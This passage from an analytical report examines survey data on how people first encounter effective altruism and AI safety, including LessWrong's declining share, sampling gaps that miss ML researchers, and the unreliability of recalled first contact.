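| A class or teacher at school | 5 (8%) | 9 (14%) |
| A school or other club | 4 (6%) | 9 (14%) |
| Peter Singer | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| A friend | 3 (5%) | 13 (21%) |
| LessWrong or the rationality community | 2 (3%) | 3 (5%) |
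| 80,000 Hours | 1 (2%) | 3 (5%) |
| Unclear or no answer | 13 (21%) | 9 (14%) |

The first two routes hardly appear in the EA Survey, and educational courses of all kinds account for only about 3% of first contacts there. But Leaf's own share is high partly because everyone in the sample had applied to Leaf. The sample is also only 63 people. Even if it were random, LessWrong's true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 11%, a range that includes the 6–7% in the 2024 EA Survey. The difference for 80,000 Hours is too large to attribute to chance, but teenagers have less reason than graduates to look for careers advice.

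Rethink Priorities has also surveyed American students in general and students at elite universities. In both groups, classes and other contact on campus were among the most common ways students had heard of effective altruism. But a student who has heard of it in a class has not necessarily joined, let alone started working on AI safety. The EA Survey may therefore describe the people who join quite well even if it misses most of those who have only heard of the movement.

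The same kind of gap could matter more for AI safety itself. A machine learning researcher who moved into safety work without using LessWrong or thinking of herself as an effective altruist would not appear in either community's survey, and Open Philanthropy's surveys could easily have missed her too.

A researcher who did not consider herself an effective altruist could be left out of the EA Survey's main results even if she took it. In 2014, 966 respondents had heard of effective altruism and said whether the label fitted them, and the analysts left out the 171 who said it did not. The 2017 survey encouraged people to say yes if they broadly agreed with the ideas, even if they disliked the label. That would include some researchers who avoid the term, but not those who have no interest in the movement.

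Surveys that miss people like this researcher overstate the importance of every community route, including 80,000 Hours, university groups and the essays. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their top influences. If the survey missed a third of the people in the field, and none of them would have named him, the true share would be 7.5%, or 5.6% if it missed half. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the missing people must have read him too.

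Because of this bias, the essays' share of all entrants could also be falling faster than any survey of the community would show, if more people now enter AI safety through ordinary careers in machine learning. The bias can't explain why LessWrong's share fell in the EA Surveys, however, because those surveys measure only how people came to effective altruism.

### How well do people remember?

Mulcahy and colleagues warned that their respondents might be recalling events from long ago. Two of the surveys allow a simple check on self-reports, because the organisers recorded which link people used and also asked how they had found the survey.

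The link people used to reach the survey often didn't match where they said they had found it. Hurford and colleagues report that in 2014 only 45.1% of the people who had used the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. In 2017 the match for the effective altruism newsletter was better, at 73%. These people had usually found the survey very recently, whereas first contact can have happened ten years earlier.

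Not all of these answers were mistakes. Someone might have seen the survey on Facebook, ignored it, and clicked the link on LessWrong a week later. Either answer would be reasonable, because "found" could mean either occasion. First contact is similarly ambiguous, since people can come across the name and the ideas in different places.

Simple forgetting would tend to make LessWrong's decline look smaller than it was. Suppose that 30% of an early group had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but a fifth of the group had forgotten and picked one of ten sources at random. LessWrong's reported share would be 26%. Newer members have had less time to forget, so their figures should be closer to the truth.

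Memory could create a false decline only if older members named LessWrong when they had started somewhere else. Someone who spent years on the site, for example, might assume she first heard of effective altruism there. But LessWrong was already the most common answer in 2014, when early members were remembering only a few years back, so such errors are unlikely to account for much of its early lead.

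The teenagers' answers suggest that the figures also depend on how a survey handles people with several sources. Most of the teenagers can't have been remembering very far back, but many described more than one source, and the share credited to a friend was 5% or 21% depending on how Leaf's organiser counted. The EA Survey makes respondents choose one source themselves, so two people with the same history and perfect memories can give different answers.
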